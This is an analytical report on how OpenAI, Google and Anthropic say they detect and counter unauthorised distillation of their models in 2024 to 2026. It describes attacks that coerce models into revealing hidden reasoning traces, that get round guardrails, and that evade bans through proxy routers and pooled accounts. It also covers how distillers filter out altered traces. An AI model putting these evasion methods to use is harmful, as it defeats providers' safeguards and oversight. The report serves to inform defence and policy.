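# How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they detect and stop unauthorised distillation, 2024 to 2026

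## What distillation is and where providers disclose it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models, mostly to turn a large, expensive model into a smaller, cheaper one. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to complain that other companies were distilling ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They call this a "distillation attack" or "illicit distillation". A plainer name is unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the terms of service of the teacher's provider.

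The providers object that distillation lets a rival copy their models' abilities for a fraction of the time and money. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the copy probably won't keep the original's safeguards. The providers have an obvious commercial interest in the matter, and nearly all the evidence is on their own servers.

### How a student learns from a teacher

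In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) traced distillation to work at Google in 2015 on image and speech recognition. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. At that stage, the student model learned from the teacher model's full set of probabilities. Given a photograph, a teacher might put 90% on "dog", 9% on "wolf" and 1% on "cat", and training pushed the student's percentages towards the same values. The 9% on "wolf" gave the student information that the label "dog" alone would not.

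A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet normally gets only text, so distilling a language model means, in Toner's description, prompting it for outputs that can be used to train a different model.

The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on answers. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the company's security analysts give this as a common recipe: put problems from a particular field to the teacher, collect the answers, and train the student on the results. Suppose the question is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens (words or word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student to lower the sum, over all the tokens, of

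−log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token, given the question and the answer so far. The sum is low when the student gives high probability to exactly what the teacher wrote.

An answer alone doesn't show how the teacher reached it. Current models write out step-by-step text before they answer, and this reasoning trace (or "chain of thought") is worth more to a developer than the answer. The training calculation is the same, but the trace now comes before the answer, so the student practises each intermediate step instead of having to work out the steps itself. Providers therefore usually hide the trace or show only a summary. Gemini users typically see summarised traces. Anthropic describes a similar step for Claude in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, and says that summaries make stolen transcripts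 less useful for training. Much of the traffic in the later disclosures consists of attempts to extract the full trace.

The teacher can also work as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores each one against a rubric, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the student more likely to give high-scoring answers. The student may receive only these scores and never train on the teacher's text. In February 2026, Anthropic listed this kind of grading among the things that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, wanted from Claude. The Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo defined distillation this way the same month, as an established model judging the quality of a newer model's answers. The providers use the word more broadly, to cover all three uses and some related ones, such as having the teacher invent practice tasks or clean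 up text that a developer has already collected.

Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but it doesn't give the developer a copy of the teacher. Stealing the teacher itself would mean stealing its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, which Toner put at several terabytes for today's leading systems. Toner judged it unclear from public information how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. She thought it had likely helped somewhat, but doubted that it was the main reason they keep up.

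### What the terms of service forbid

Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash series, and Google Cloud sells customers a distillation service. Academics distil commercial models for research, and Toner described this as largely accepted so long as no one uses the result to compete with the provider. Forbidden distillation could use the same training code as all of these cases, but it differs from them in permission and purpose.

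Google's terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission, and the company warns of takedowns and legal action. It also calls the practice intellectual property theft. Toner was more careful, saying that the three American companies had found a breach of their terms, which is a contractual violation. She left open whether it could also count as taking trade secrets by improper means.

Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab with a Claude account is in breach however it uses the model. Breaking this regional rule does not necessarily involve distillation, which is easy to forget when reading the disclosures. For example, a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller to fix a bug breaks the rule without distilling the model.

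The companies also define distillation attacks differently. Anthropic's September definition covers only covert campaigns on an industrial scale. Google's covers anyone who uses legitimate access to probe a model systematically and trains another on the results, and its analysts say the culprits include researchers as well as private companies. A "distillation attack" on Gemini could therefore be much smaller than one on Claude.

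Providers can't simply refuse requests made for distillation, because the offence mostly happens later and elsewhere, when someone adds the answers to a training set. The request itself often looks like ordinary work. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with the reasoning fully shown, which any business analyst might send. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Grading requests are no easier to spot, since a firm testing its own customer-service bot also sends a model many answers to score.

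Requests that try to extract hidden reasoning are a clearer sign of distillation, and Anthropic has built detectors for them. A single such request might still come from a curious user. Toner warned the senators that many of the steps companies might take against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too.

### Exchanges, accounts and resellers

Since the pattern matters more than the single message, the disclosures are full of counts, and the units need some care.

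An *exchange* is one request to a model and its response. Anthropic reports scale in exchanges, while Google counted "prompts", which are the requests alone. One exchange may be a one-word grade or a long stretch of programming, so the number of exchanges measures traffic but is a poor measure of how much usable training data anybody got.

An *account* is the identity used to send requests, with its login, access key and payment method. One organisation can run thousands of accounts, and many people can send requests through the same account.

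Much of the traffic comes through *proxy services*, resellers that pass customers' requests to a model using accounts they control. Anthropic also calls them "transfer stations". According to its September report, these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards, and often use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February it described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. Some resellers also save and sell transcripts of the requests and responses, so a lab can train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude a request.

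*Request metadata* is everything about a request other than its text, including the network address it came from, the time, the client software and the payment details. If forty accounts share a payment method and send requests at the same times, the same people probably control them, even if every prompt is harmless. A *campaign* is traffic from many accounts that a provider judges to serve one organisation's distillation effort.

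*Attribution* is the judgement that a named organisation is behind the accounts. It is separate from detecting distillation, and a provider can get one right and the other wrong, particularly when several labs buy access from the same reseller. For its February cases, Anthropic relied on matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had observed the same actors.

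### Where the disclosures appear

The companies have disclosed their findings in regular threat reports, blog posts specifically about distillation, letters to legislators and remarks to the press. The information they give varies considerably between these formats.

Providers have made some of their biggest accusations in letters to Congress. OpenAI wrote to the US House select committee on China on 12 February 2026. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee that April gives the letter's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI released the text publicly. The letter was a lobbying document as well as a disclosure, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* highlighted its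 passages on China's new electricity capacity and ChatGPT's monthly growth. Anthropic's letter of 10 June 2026 went to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It became known when Reuters saw a copy, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the story.

Remarks to the press give less detail. In February 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called Gemini's experience a "canary in the coal mine" for smaller firms, Dataconomy reported. The most recent item, from early December 2026, is a report in The Information rather than a company statement. It cited two unnamed people as saying that Google was banning suspicious accounts because Chinese developers were distilling its new Gemini 4 models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), a summary of that story, labels it a rumour.

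Providers publish regular threat reports to describe misuse, but they were late to include distillation. OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024, but two from 2026 do not disclose that it had a distillation problem. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came out in February, the same month as the letter about DeepSeek, and its cases are romance scams, fake law firms and covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June report, deals only with influence operations.

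Anthropic calls its February 2026 post its "first disclosure" of distillation, which came after the threat reports it published in March, August and November 2025. The November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), concerns a single hacking operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Distillation first appeared in Anthropic's threat reports in the September 2026 edition, as one of seven areas of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates that edition to 10 September.

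Google's report of 12 February 2026 appears to be the first regular threat report from any of the three companies with a section on distillation. Mahmood dates the first highly publicised case, DeepSeek's R1, to early 2025, about a year before that report. Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI raised the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. None of the three companies appears to have made a public accusation in 2024.

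On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory, which EconoTimes covered in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). On 12 October, Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), a post about results. Reuters covered the post the next day in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

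### Timeline of disclosures

| Date | Who disclosed | Channel | Accused | Headline figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI | Private warnings and public remarks | DeepSeek | No traffic count reported | Taipei Times; Anthropic |
| 12 February 2026 | Google | Regular threat report, with remarks to the press | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
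| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | Letter to a House committee | DeepSeek | No traffic count reported | Taipei Times |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | Single-topic post | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Letter to two senators | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | The Standard |
| 8 September 2026 | National Security Agency and other US agencies | Government advisory | Six Chinese companies | No traffic count reported | EconoTimes |
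| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Regular threat report | Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Exchanges: Alibaba over 151 million, Moonshot over 23 million, DeepSeek over 12.1 million, Zhipu over 3.4 million, Xiaomi over 400,000 | Anthropic |
| 12 October 2026 | Anthropic | Single-topic post | Zhipu, as an example | Data harvested by distillers down by around 90 to 99 percent | Anthropic |
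| Early December 2026 | Unnamed people familiar with Google DeepMind's discussions | Press report | Chinese AI developers | No traffic count reported | AIAIAI.FYI |

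## OpenAI and DeepSeek, from the 2024 traffic to the 2026 letter to Congress

OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek is the oldest of these cases and includes the fewest figures. OpenAI made guarded remarks to reporters in January 2025, gave evidence to a congressional committee that spring, and sent the same committee a letter in February 2026. Its claims grew firmer each time, but it kept most of the evidence internal. The exact wording of each claim therefore matters, as does who made it.

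### The traffic of 2024

Microsoft, then OpenAI's partner and largest investor, spotted the activity first. The main account, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extracting a large amount of data in the autumn of 2024 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the paid connection that lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. The researchers believed the individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The sources thought the activity could be a breach of OpenAI's terms or a way around its limits on how much data a customer may obtain.

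This attribution is weak, and "a large amount" is vague. Any company with a popular product built on OpenAI's models also draws a lot of data through the API, so the volume alone is little evidence of distillation. Presumably something else about the traffic made Microsoft suspicious, but the sources didn't say what.

The two companies then blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which summarised reporting by Bloomberg and the Financial Times. In a more general statement, OpenAI told Fortune that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts to distil its models and had revoked the access of accounts that made them, but it declined to give details about DeepSeek (Beatrice Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*).

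The date of the blocks is unclear. MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025) puts them in August and credits Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's story of 29 January says Microsoft noticed the traffic only in the autumn. There may have been two rounds of blocking, or one of the dates may be wrong. MacRumors also says the companies connected the accounts to DeepSeek only after blocking them.

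An account that lost access in August 2024 could not have collected answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the obvious one to distil for a rival like R1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September and the full version in December. The account could still have gathered material for V3, the general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later turned into R1, but that would have been a much less direct way to develop R1's reasoning.

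### What OpenAI claimed in January 2025

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models began with V3 and grew when R1 came out in January 2025. R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and on 27 January technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he didn't describe the evidence.

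OpenAI's reply to Sacks's remarks was more careful. It said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", and promised to share more as it learned more. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025). That headline makes a much stronger claim than the statement it reports. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* pointed out that OpenAI had provided no proof. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund where it began, did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions.

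The same week, DeepSeek openly used the word "distilled" in its own research to describe using R1 as the teacher and other companies' open-source models as the students. This was not an admission that it had distilled OpenAI's models, though it could be mistaken for one. Mahmood later cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve R1, but that doesn't settle whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, since external data can come from almost anywhere.

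### The evidence to the House committee in April 2025

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of distillation, of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, and of slanting its answers to suit the party. It was just as interested in chips. According to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, the committee wanted Nvidia to disclose its large customers in 11 Asian countries and believed DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors.

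The committee drew on testimony from OpenAI that went well beyond the January statements. The suspects were now DeepSeek employees, whereas Microsoft's researchers had seen only people who might be linked to the company. According to the passage that CTech quotes, the employees got around guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract "reasoning outputs". OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to get past that protection.

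CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* cites the same report's rough figure of dozens of accounts bought by people using aliases. This is the closest figure to an account count in the whole affair. It is hard to interpret without a count of requests, because dozens of accounts could produce a useful training set if each ran around the clock, but very little if their owners used them by hand.

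The passage quoted by CTech says reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, but does not claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The House Select Committee on the CCP went further in the press release announcing its findings, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which stated without qualification that DeepSeek's system was trained on unlawfully obtained material. A breach of OpenAI's terms is not necessarily unlawful in that sense.

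According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI also gave the committee its observations of R1 itself and said that DeepSeek had most likely used open-source AI as well. The second claim complicates OpenAI's case a little, because if R1 was distilled from several models, it is harder to say how much any one of them contributed.

### The letter of 12 February 2026

Ten months later OpenAI wrote to the committee again, this time mainly about what DeepSeek was doing at the time of the letter. Bloomberg's story on the letter, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, describes an effort to train R1's successor. The letter is therefore poor evidence about R1, although people often cite it as if it settled the previous year's argument.

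OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. It said these people reached the models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and other methods that hid where the requests came from. Such a router works like a proxy service, so OpenAI sees the router's account and network address instead of the customer's. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models and automatically collect the outputs for distillation.

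OpenAI did not make all these claims with the same confidence. It wrote "we also know" about the code, but Bloomberg's reporters described the finding about accounts and routers as something an internal review "suggests". The claim about code also concerns "U.S. AI models" in general, so it doesn't establish how much of the collecting happened on OpenAI's own service. Neither Bloomberg nor Seetharaman and Arámburo reported how OpenAI learned of the code. A provider can often infer from the timing and format of requests that a script is sending them, without having seen the script.

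In the letter, OpenAI also complained of networks of unauthorised resellers and said the distillation it saw came largely from China and occasionally from Russia. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen Chinese AI companies and university labs using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competitor. Such usage could still have another purpose, such as ordinary research at a university lab. OpenAI acknowledged in the letter that distillation has legitimate uses, but said it forbids using its outputs to imitate its frontier models.

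Some accounts overstated the letter. FDD said it accused DeepSeek of stealing OpenAI's intellectual property and described possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg and The Deep View reported a milder claim, that copied models often lack the original's safeguards. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said the same day that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". OpenAI declined to discuss the letter with Bloomberg, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded.

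OpenAI also had something to gain from the letter. It was writing to legislators who already distrusted DeepSeek, and it accompanied its evidence with national security arguments, saying that DeepSeek's chatbot censors answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square and that Chinese developers cut corners on safety. Some members of Congress were also unhappy that President Trump had moved at the end of 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg pointed out OpenAI's commercial interest, since many Chinese models have no subscription fee and OpenAI charges for its best ones. OpenAI's observations could still be accurate, but a company that wants lawmakers to act has little reason to include innocent explanations for what it saw, and it doesn't have to describe its methods in a letter to Congress.

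### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's oldest defence is to give customers less to copy. When it released o1, it hid the model's actual chain of thought. In January 2025 it told Nolan that it also followed "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models" to protect its intellectual property. Nolan noted that o1's visible answers still went step by step, which might be enough to help train a rival. According to OpenAI's own evidence to the House committee, the protection around the hidden reasoning also failed at least some of the time.

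OpenAI's second defence is detection. At a press briefing in July 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a system that the company had outlined in the February letter. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, the system combines machine learning with human review to look for users who are scoring model responses, trying to extract reasoning, or generating large amounts of synthetic data (text written by a model for use in training).

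The list makes sense because these signs match the main ways of using a teacher model. But paying customers also routinely score answers and generate synthetic data. A hospital software company, for example, may make up patient records to avoid using real ones. OpenAI hasn't said how it sets the thresholds, how many cases go to a human reviewer or how often the reviewer clears the customer.

The third defence is banning users. OpenAI told Congress that it proactively removes users who appear to be distilling its models to develop rivals. It did not publish how many users it had banned or how many had appealed successfully.

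OpenAI wrote in the letter that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite the company's enforcement. According to The Deep View, the methods changed because of the safeguards. This fits displacement, in which banned traffic moves to new accounts and routes. DeepSeek's staff would not have needed disguised routers if they could have used ordinary accounts. Alternatively, OpenAI may have got better at noticing routers that people had been using all along. A count of detected traffic over time, with a note of when the detection methods changed, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI has not released one.

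Brockman sounded more confident in July. He accepted that the public had good reason to care about distillation but said that solving it was ultimately "a technical question". That is slightly at odds with OpenAI's earlier lobbying for government action. He may well have meant that both are necessary, but he gave reporters no results showing how far the technical work had progressed.

OpenAI has added little else in 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about adversarial distillation from China on their platforms. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the US agencies' September advisory named GPT among the models Chinese companies had targeted. Neither report gives a traffic count for OpenAI.

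### From an account to a trained model

Even if everything OpenAI told Congress is accurate, showing that its models' outputs trained a particular DeepSeek model would require further evidence that DeepSeek's staff collected enough outputs useful for training and that the company included them in that model's training data. The larger claim, that distillation explains DeepSeek's success, would also require evidence that the model would be clearly worse without those outputs.

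The accounts show that people at DeepSeek had access to OpenAI's models, if OpenAI identified them correctly. But the staff of any AI lab have ordinary reasons to use a competitor's model, such as getting help with programming or comparing it with their own. The code is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers who compare models normally write a script that sends each one thousands of test questions and saves the answers. To the provider, this could look a lot like collecting training data.

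The disguised routers do not prove distillation either, because anyone blocked by OpenAI's access restrictions would need a disguised route for any purpose. They do show that DeepSeek's employees knew about the restrictions and meant to get around them, which breaks a different rule from the one against distillation.

The extraction of reasoning is much harder to explain innocently. A lab that only wants to compare scores needs the final answers and has little use for the hidden steps, which are very useful for training a reasoning model. Together with the automated collection, this makes distillation the most likely explanation for at least some of the traffic. Anthropic later described similar behaviour and traced accounts on its own service to specific DeepSeek researchers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration of Anthropic's account.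 The two companies saw the same pattern on separate systems, but they have the same commercial interest, and neither could see what happened inside DeepSeek.

Nolan noted in January 2025 that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI might find it difficult to prove exactly what the company had done. Direct evidence could be the training set itself, records of how DeepSeek assembled it, or testimony from a credible witness who had worked on it. OpenAI has not said that it has any of these.

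An outsider can also examine the finished model for traces of its teacher. The strongest evidence would be R1 reproducing long, unusual passages that, according to OpenAI's logs, went only to the suspect accounts, since that would be unlikely to happen by coincidence. A general resemblance in style or reasoning is weaker evidence, because people have posted a huge amount of ChatGPT's writing on the web. According to the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), DeepSeek lists crawls of the public internet and data licensed from third parties among its data sources. Either could include ChatGPT's text without DeepSeek sending OpenAI a request. Resemblance can also point to more than one teacher. FDD mentions that some developers suspected DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini when it updated R1 in mid-2025.

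Even if OpenAI had found no accounts belonging to DeepSeek employees, it could not have ruled out distillation, because some resellers sell saved transcripts that DeepSeek could have bought.

How much the outputs helped is even harder to establish. The clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with the outputs and once without, and only DeepSeek could do that for its own model. The distillation claims are compatible with DeepSeek's low reported training costs, although FDD argued that the two contradicted each other. Bloomberg gives the computing time for V3's full training as 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. That figure could be accurate even if some of the training text came from ChatGPT, because it doesn't measure what the text cost to produce. Toner judged the evidence that Chinese companies had distilled American models to be strong but left open how much they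 gained, which seems about right for DeepSeek and OpenAI.

OpenAI could fill some of the gaps without DeepSeek's help. It should be able to work out how many accounts it tied to DeepSeek's employees, how many of those accounts it banned, when they were active, which models they queried and how many requests they sent. It could publish these details without revealing how its detectors work. Anthropic published several of them for its own cases eleven days after OpenAI's letter.

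## Google's account of a 100,000-prompt campaign against Gemini

On 12 February 2026, the day OpenAI sent its letter, Google reported that one campaign against Gemini had used over 100,000 prompts. The account is little more than a hundred words long, in a long quarterly report mostly about hackers, phishing and malware.

### The case study

Google Threat Intelligence Group classified the campaign as "reasoning trace coercion", meaning attempts to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Its analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of tasks. They said Google's systems recognised the attack "in real time" and "lowered the risk", protecting the internal reasoning traces.

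The motive is plausible, because a developer with plenty of training material in English may have very little worked reasoning in Thai or Arabic, and Gemini could supply it. But breadth alone is weak evidence, because a researcher testing Gemini in different languages would also send a wide range of questions. The attempts to get at the hidden reasoning are stronger evidence. However, the one instruction that Google quotes concerns the language Gemini reasons in, and a company whose app shows customers the model's thinking might want to control that too. Google wrote only that the breadth "suggests" an attempt to copy Gemini, and the published evidence supports little more than that. Google did not report finding a model trained on the answers.

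Google's wording allows two explanations for how the count reached 100,000 if Google recognised the campaign in real time. Its systems may have kept answering suspicious prompts but withheld the full reasoning, so the count could keep climbing without much harm to Google. Or they may have detected the campaign only after a while, and analysts later added the earlier prompts from the logs. In the second case, the sender would have obtained much more useful material.

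"Lowered the risk" is also a modest claim, because some full traces could still have got out. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* made the defence sound more complete by saying that Google's systems "automatically counteracted" the prompts. Even if every trace stayed hidden, the sender presumably kept any answers Gemini gave, which can also be used for training.

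### The missing details

Google did not identify the actor. A spokesperson told NBC News that distillation attacks appeared to come from all over the world but gave no further details about suspects, according to TechBriefly (2026).

Google also left out the number of accounts and how long the campaign lasted, so it is hard to tell how difficult the campaign was to detect. If one account sent all 100,000 prompts in a day, it averaged more than one a second, and an ordinary rate limit should have caught it. If a thousand accounts sent them over three months, each averaged about one prompt a day and looked like a light user, so Google would have had to link them, which is much harder.

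ITPro quoted Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, on the "industrial-scale extraction of the models themselves". The 100,000 prompts are few compared with the more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported later that month.

Google doesn't say how many prompts Gemini answered before its systems recognised the campaign, or how many of those answers contained full reasoning. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the defence stopped nearly all of the collection or only the end of an effort that had already succeeded.

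Google also leaves unclear whether it shut down the accounts. Elsewhere in the report, it repeatedly follows descriptions of state-backed hacking with a stock sentence about disabling the assets involved, but it includes no such sentence for the distillation case. In a blog post announcing the report, Google (2026) mentioned "disabling associated accounts", but was describing the report's findings in general, including phishing and malware. Android Authority applied the remark to the distillation activity and reported that Google had blocked the accounts.

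If Google can give a suspected distiller worse answers, it also has a reason to leave the account open, because a banned distiller would probably open another.

### Companies and researchers, or state hackers?

Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for model extraction, its other name for distillation attacks. In its blog post, Google called the practice "a type of corporate espionage". In its report, Google said that in 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the "advanced persistent threat" groups or covert propaganda operations it tracks. "Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's term for skilled, patient hacking groups that usually work for governments.

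The report does describe at length how such groups used Gemini as an everyday tool. An Iranian group looked up official email addresses and worked out pretexts for approaching its targets. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters gathered information on defence companies and their technical jobs. Chinese groups asked for help with code and with analysing vulnerabilities. All of them wanted help with hacking or spying, and Google did not accuse them of training a model on Gemini's answers.

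Some press accounts misattributed the extraction attempts. ARY News' *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (2026) said Google attributed the rise in distillation attacks to adversaries in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea. Gend's *Gemini Model Extraction Attacks* made much the same claim, credited it to eWeek, and turned Google's single case into "some campaigns" of 100,000 prompts or more. The mistake probably came from the summary of Google's report, which names those countries in the paragraph right after the one on model extraction. ITPro correctly reported that the extraction attempts came from companies and researchers.

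The threat of legal action gives Google some leverage over a company that distils Gemini, because the company has customers, a reputation and perhaps assets that a court could reach. The same threat would have very little effect on a North Korean hacking unit.

Google's statement doesn't rule out Chinese companies, since they can also be private. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed Gemini among the models that six Chinese companies had targeted since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). Those six may include some of the companies that Google didn't name in February.

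### Answers that teach a student less

According to the February report, Google's countermeasures include "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance". Such defences aim to alter the teacher's output so that it stays useful to a reader but a model trained on it learns less.

This can work because a reader wants the right answer and an explanation that makes sense, while training pushes a student model to reproduce every token, including choices of word and order that a reader would barely notice. A provider can therefore try to change the details that matter most in training and leave the rest alone.

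A pioneering method called Antidistillation Sampling does this while the teacher is writing, as *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) explains. A language model gives every possible next token v a score z(v), and the higher the score, the more likely it is to choose that token. The method adjusts the score, roughly as follows:

z′(v) = z(v) + λ · d(v)

Here d(v) estimates how much the token would reduce the text's value as training data. The provider calculates it using its own stand-in student model. The number λ sets the strength of the defence.

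If the teacher is choosing between "so", with a score of 2.0, and "hence", with 1.8, it picks "so" about 55% of the time, because probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score. If d is 0 for "so" and 0.5 for "hence", and λ is 1, the score of "hence" rises to 2.3 and the chance of "so" falls to about 43%. Either word is fine for the reader, but a long trace contains thousands of such choices, and together they can make the trace worse training material.

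This may make the reasoning worse for ordinary users. In tests reported in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Antidistillation Sampling sometimes made the reasoning switch to another language even though the question was in English. The final answer could still be correct, so a test that measures only the teacher's accuracy would miss the problem. The paper argues that such defences should also have to pass tests of how fluent and usable the reasoning is.

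Another approach is to let the teacher reason normally and rewrite the trace afterwards. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested several ways of doing this, and the best reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because a capable model is also better at learning the corrupted reasoning. If this holds for much larger models, it would help providers, because their most serious competitors train strong students. The paper also judged the leading earlier methods impractical because they significantly damaged the teacher as well as the student.

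A distiller may also notice altered traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman and Choraria, 2026) points out that these can differ statistically from normal ones, so a distiller can filter them out or request new ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the outputs they collect to detect countermeasures.

Hartman and Choraria tried to make the changes harder to spot. Their method finds "thought anchors", the sentences in a trace that most influence the model's output, and deletes those whose content is redundant. A reader can still follow the reasoning, but a student is no longer trained on some of the most influential sentences. They tested this on mathematics and general reasoning problems, using two teachers of 7 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and four students of between 1 and 3 billion. The students consistently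 learned less, and the teachers performed as well as before. These models are tiny by commercial standards, however, and a company trying to catch up with Gemini would train a far larger student.

It is unclear how much of this research applies to Gemini. Antidistillation Sampling and its successors protect traces that users can see in full, whereas Google already summarises Gemini's. Google's phrase about degrading student models may refer to little more than this summarising, though the words "real-time" and "proactive" suggest a defence that switches on when its systems suspect distillation. Google has not disclosed its method or published a test showing that it works.

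If Google alters every answer, every customer gets a slightly worse product, but altering only the answers to suspicious traffic harms customers it suspects wrongly, who may never find out. For example, Google could mistake an academic's comparison of Gemini's reasoning in twenty languages for distillation and alter the answers, and the academic could then publish scores that are too low. A ban would be more disruptive, but the academic would know about it and could complain.

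### After February

Hultquist repeated his warning to other companies in a post for Google on 18 February, but wrote that the attacks were for now concentrated on the leading AI labs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's next quarterly report, published on 11 May, contained no new distillation cases or figures.

Google's May report described how hackers get large-scale, anonymous access to AI models. Some tools pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection, while others register new accounts automatically. Google had seen espionage groups linked to China using or trying out such tools, and it suggested that providers analyse data about the networks behind these tools.

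Google's suggestion also applies to distillation, since a campaign could hide behind the same tools, but detecting a shared route doesn't show what people use it for. The May report also mentions a hacking group that sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software vulnerabilities. Repetitive bulk traffic, even from someone Google would want to stop, is therefore not a reliable sign of distillation either.

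Later editions focused on AI agents that carry out hacking tasks with little human direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group called its 8 September report *From Prompting to Autonomy* and subtitled its 16 November report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

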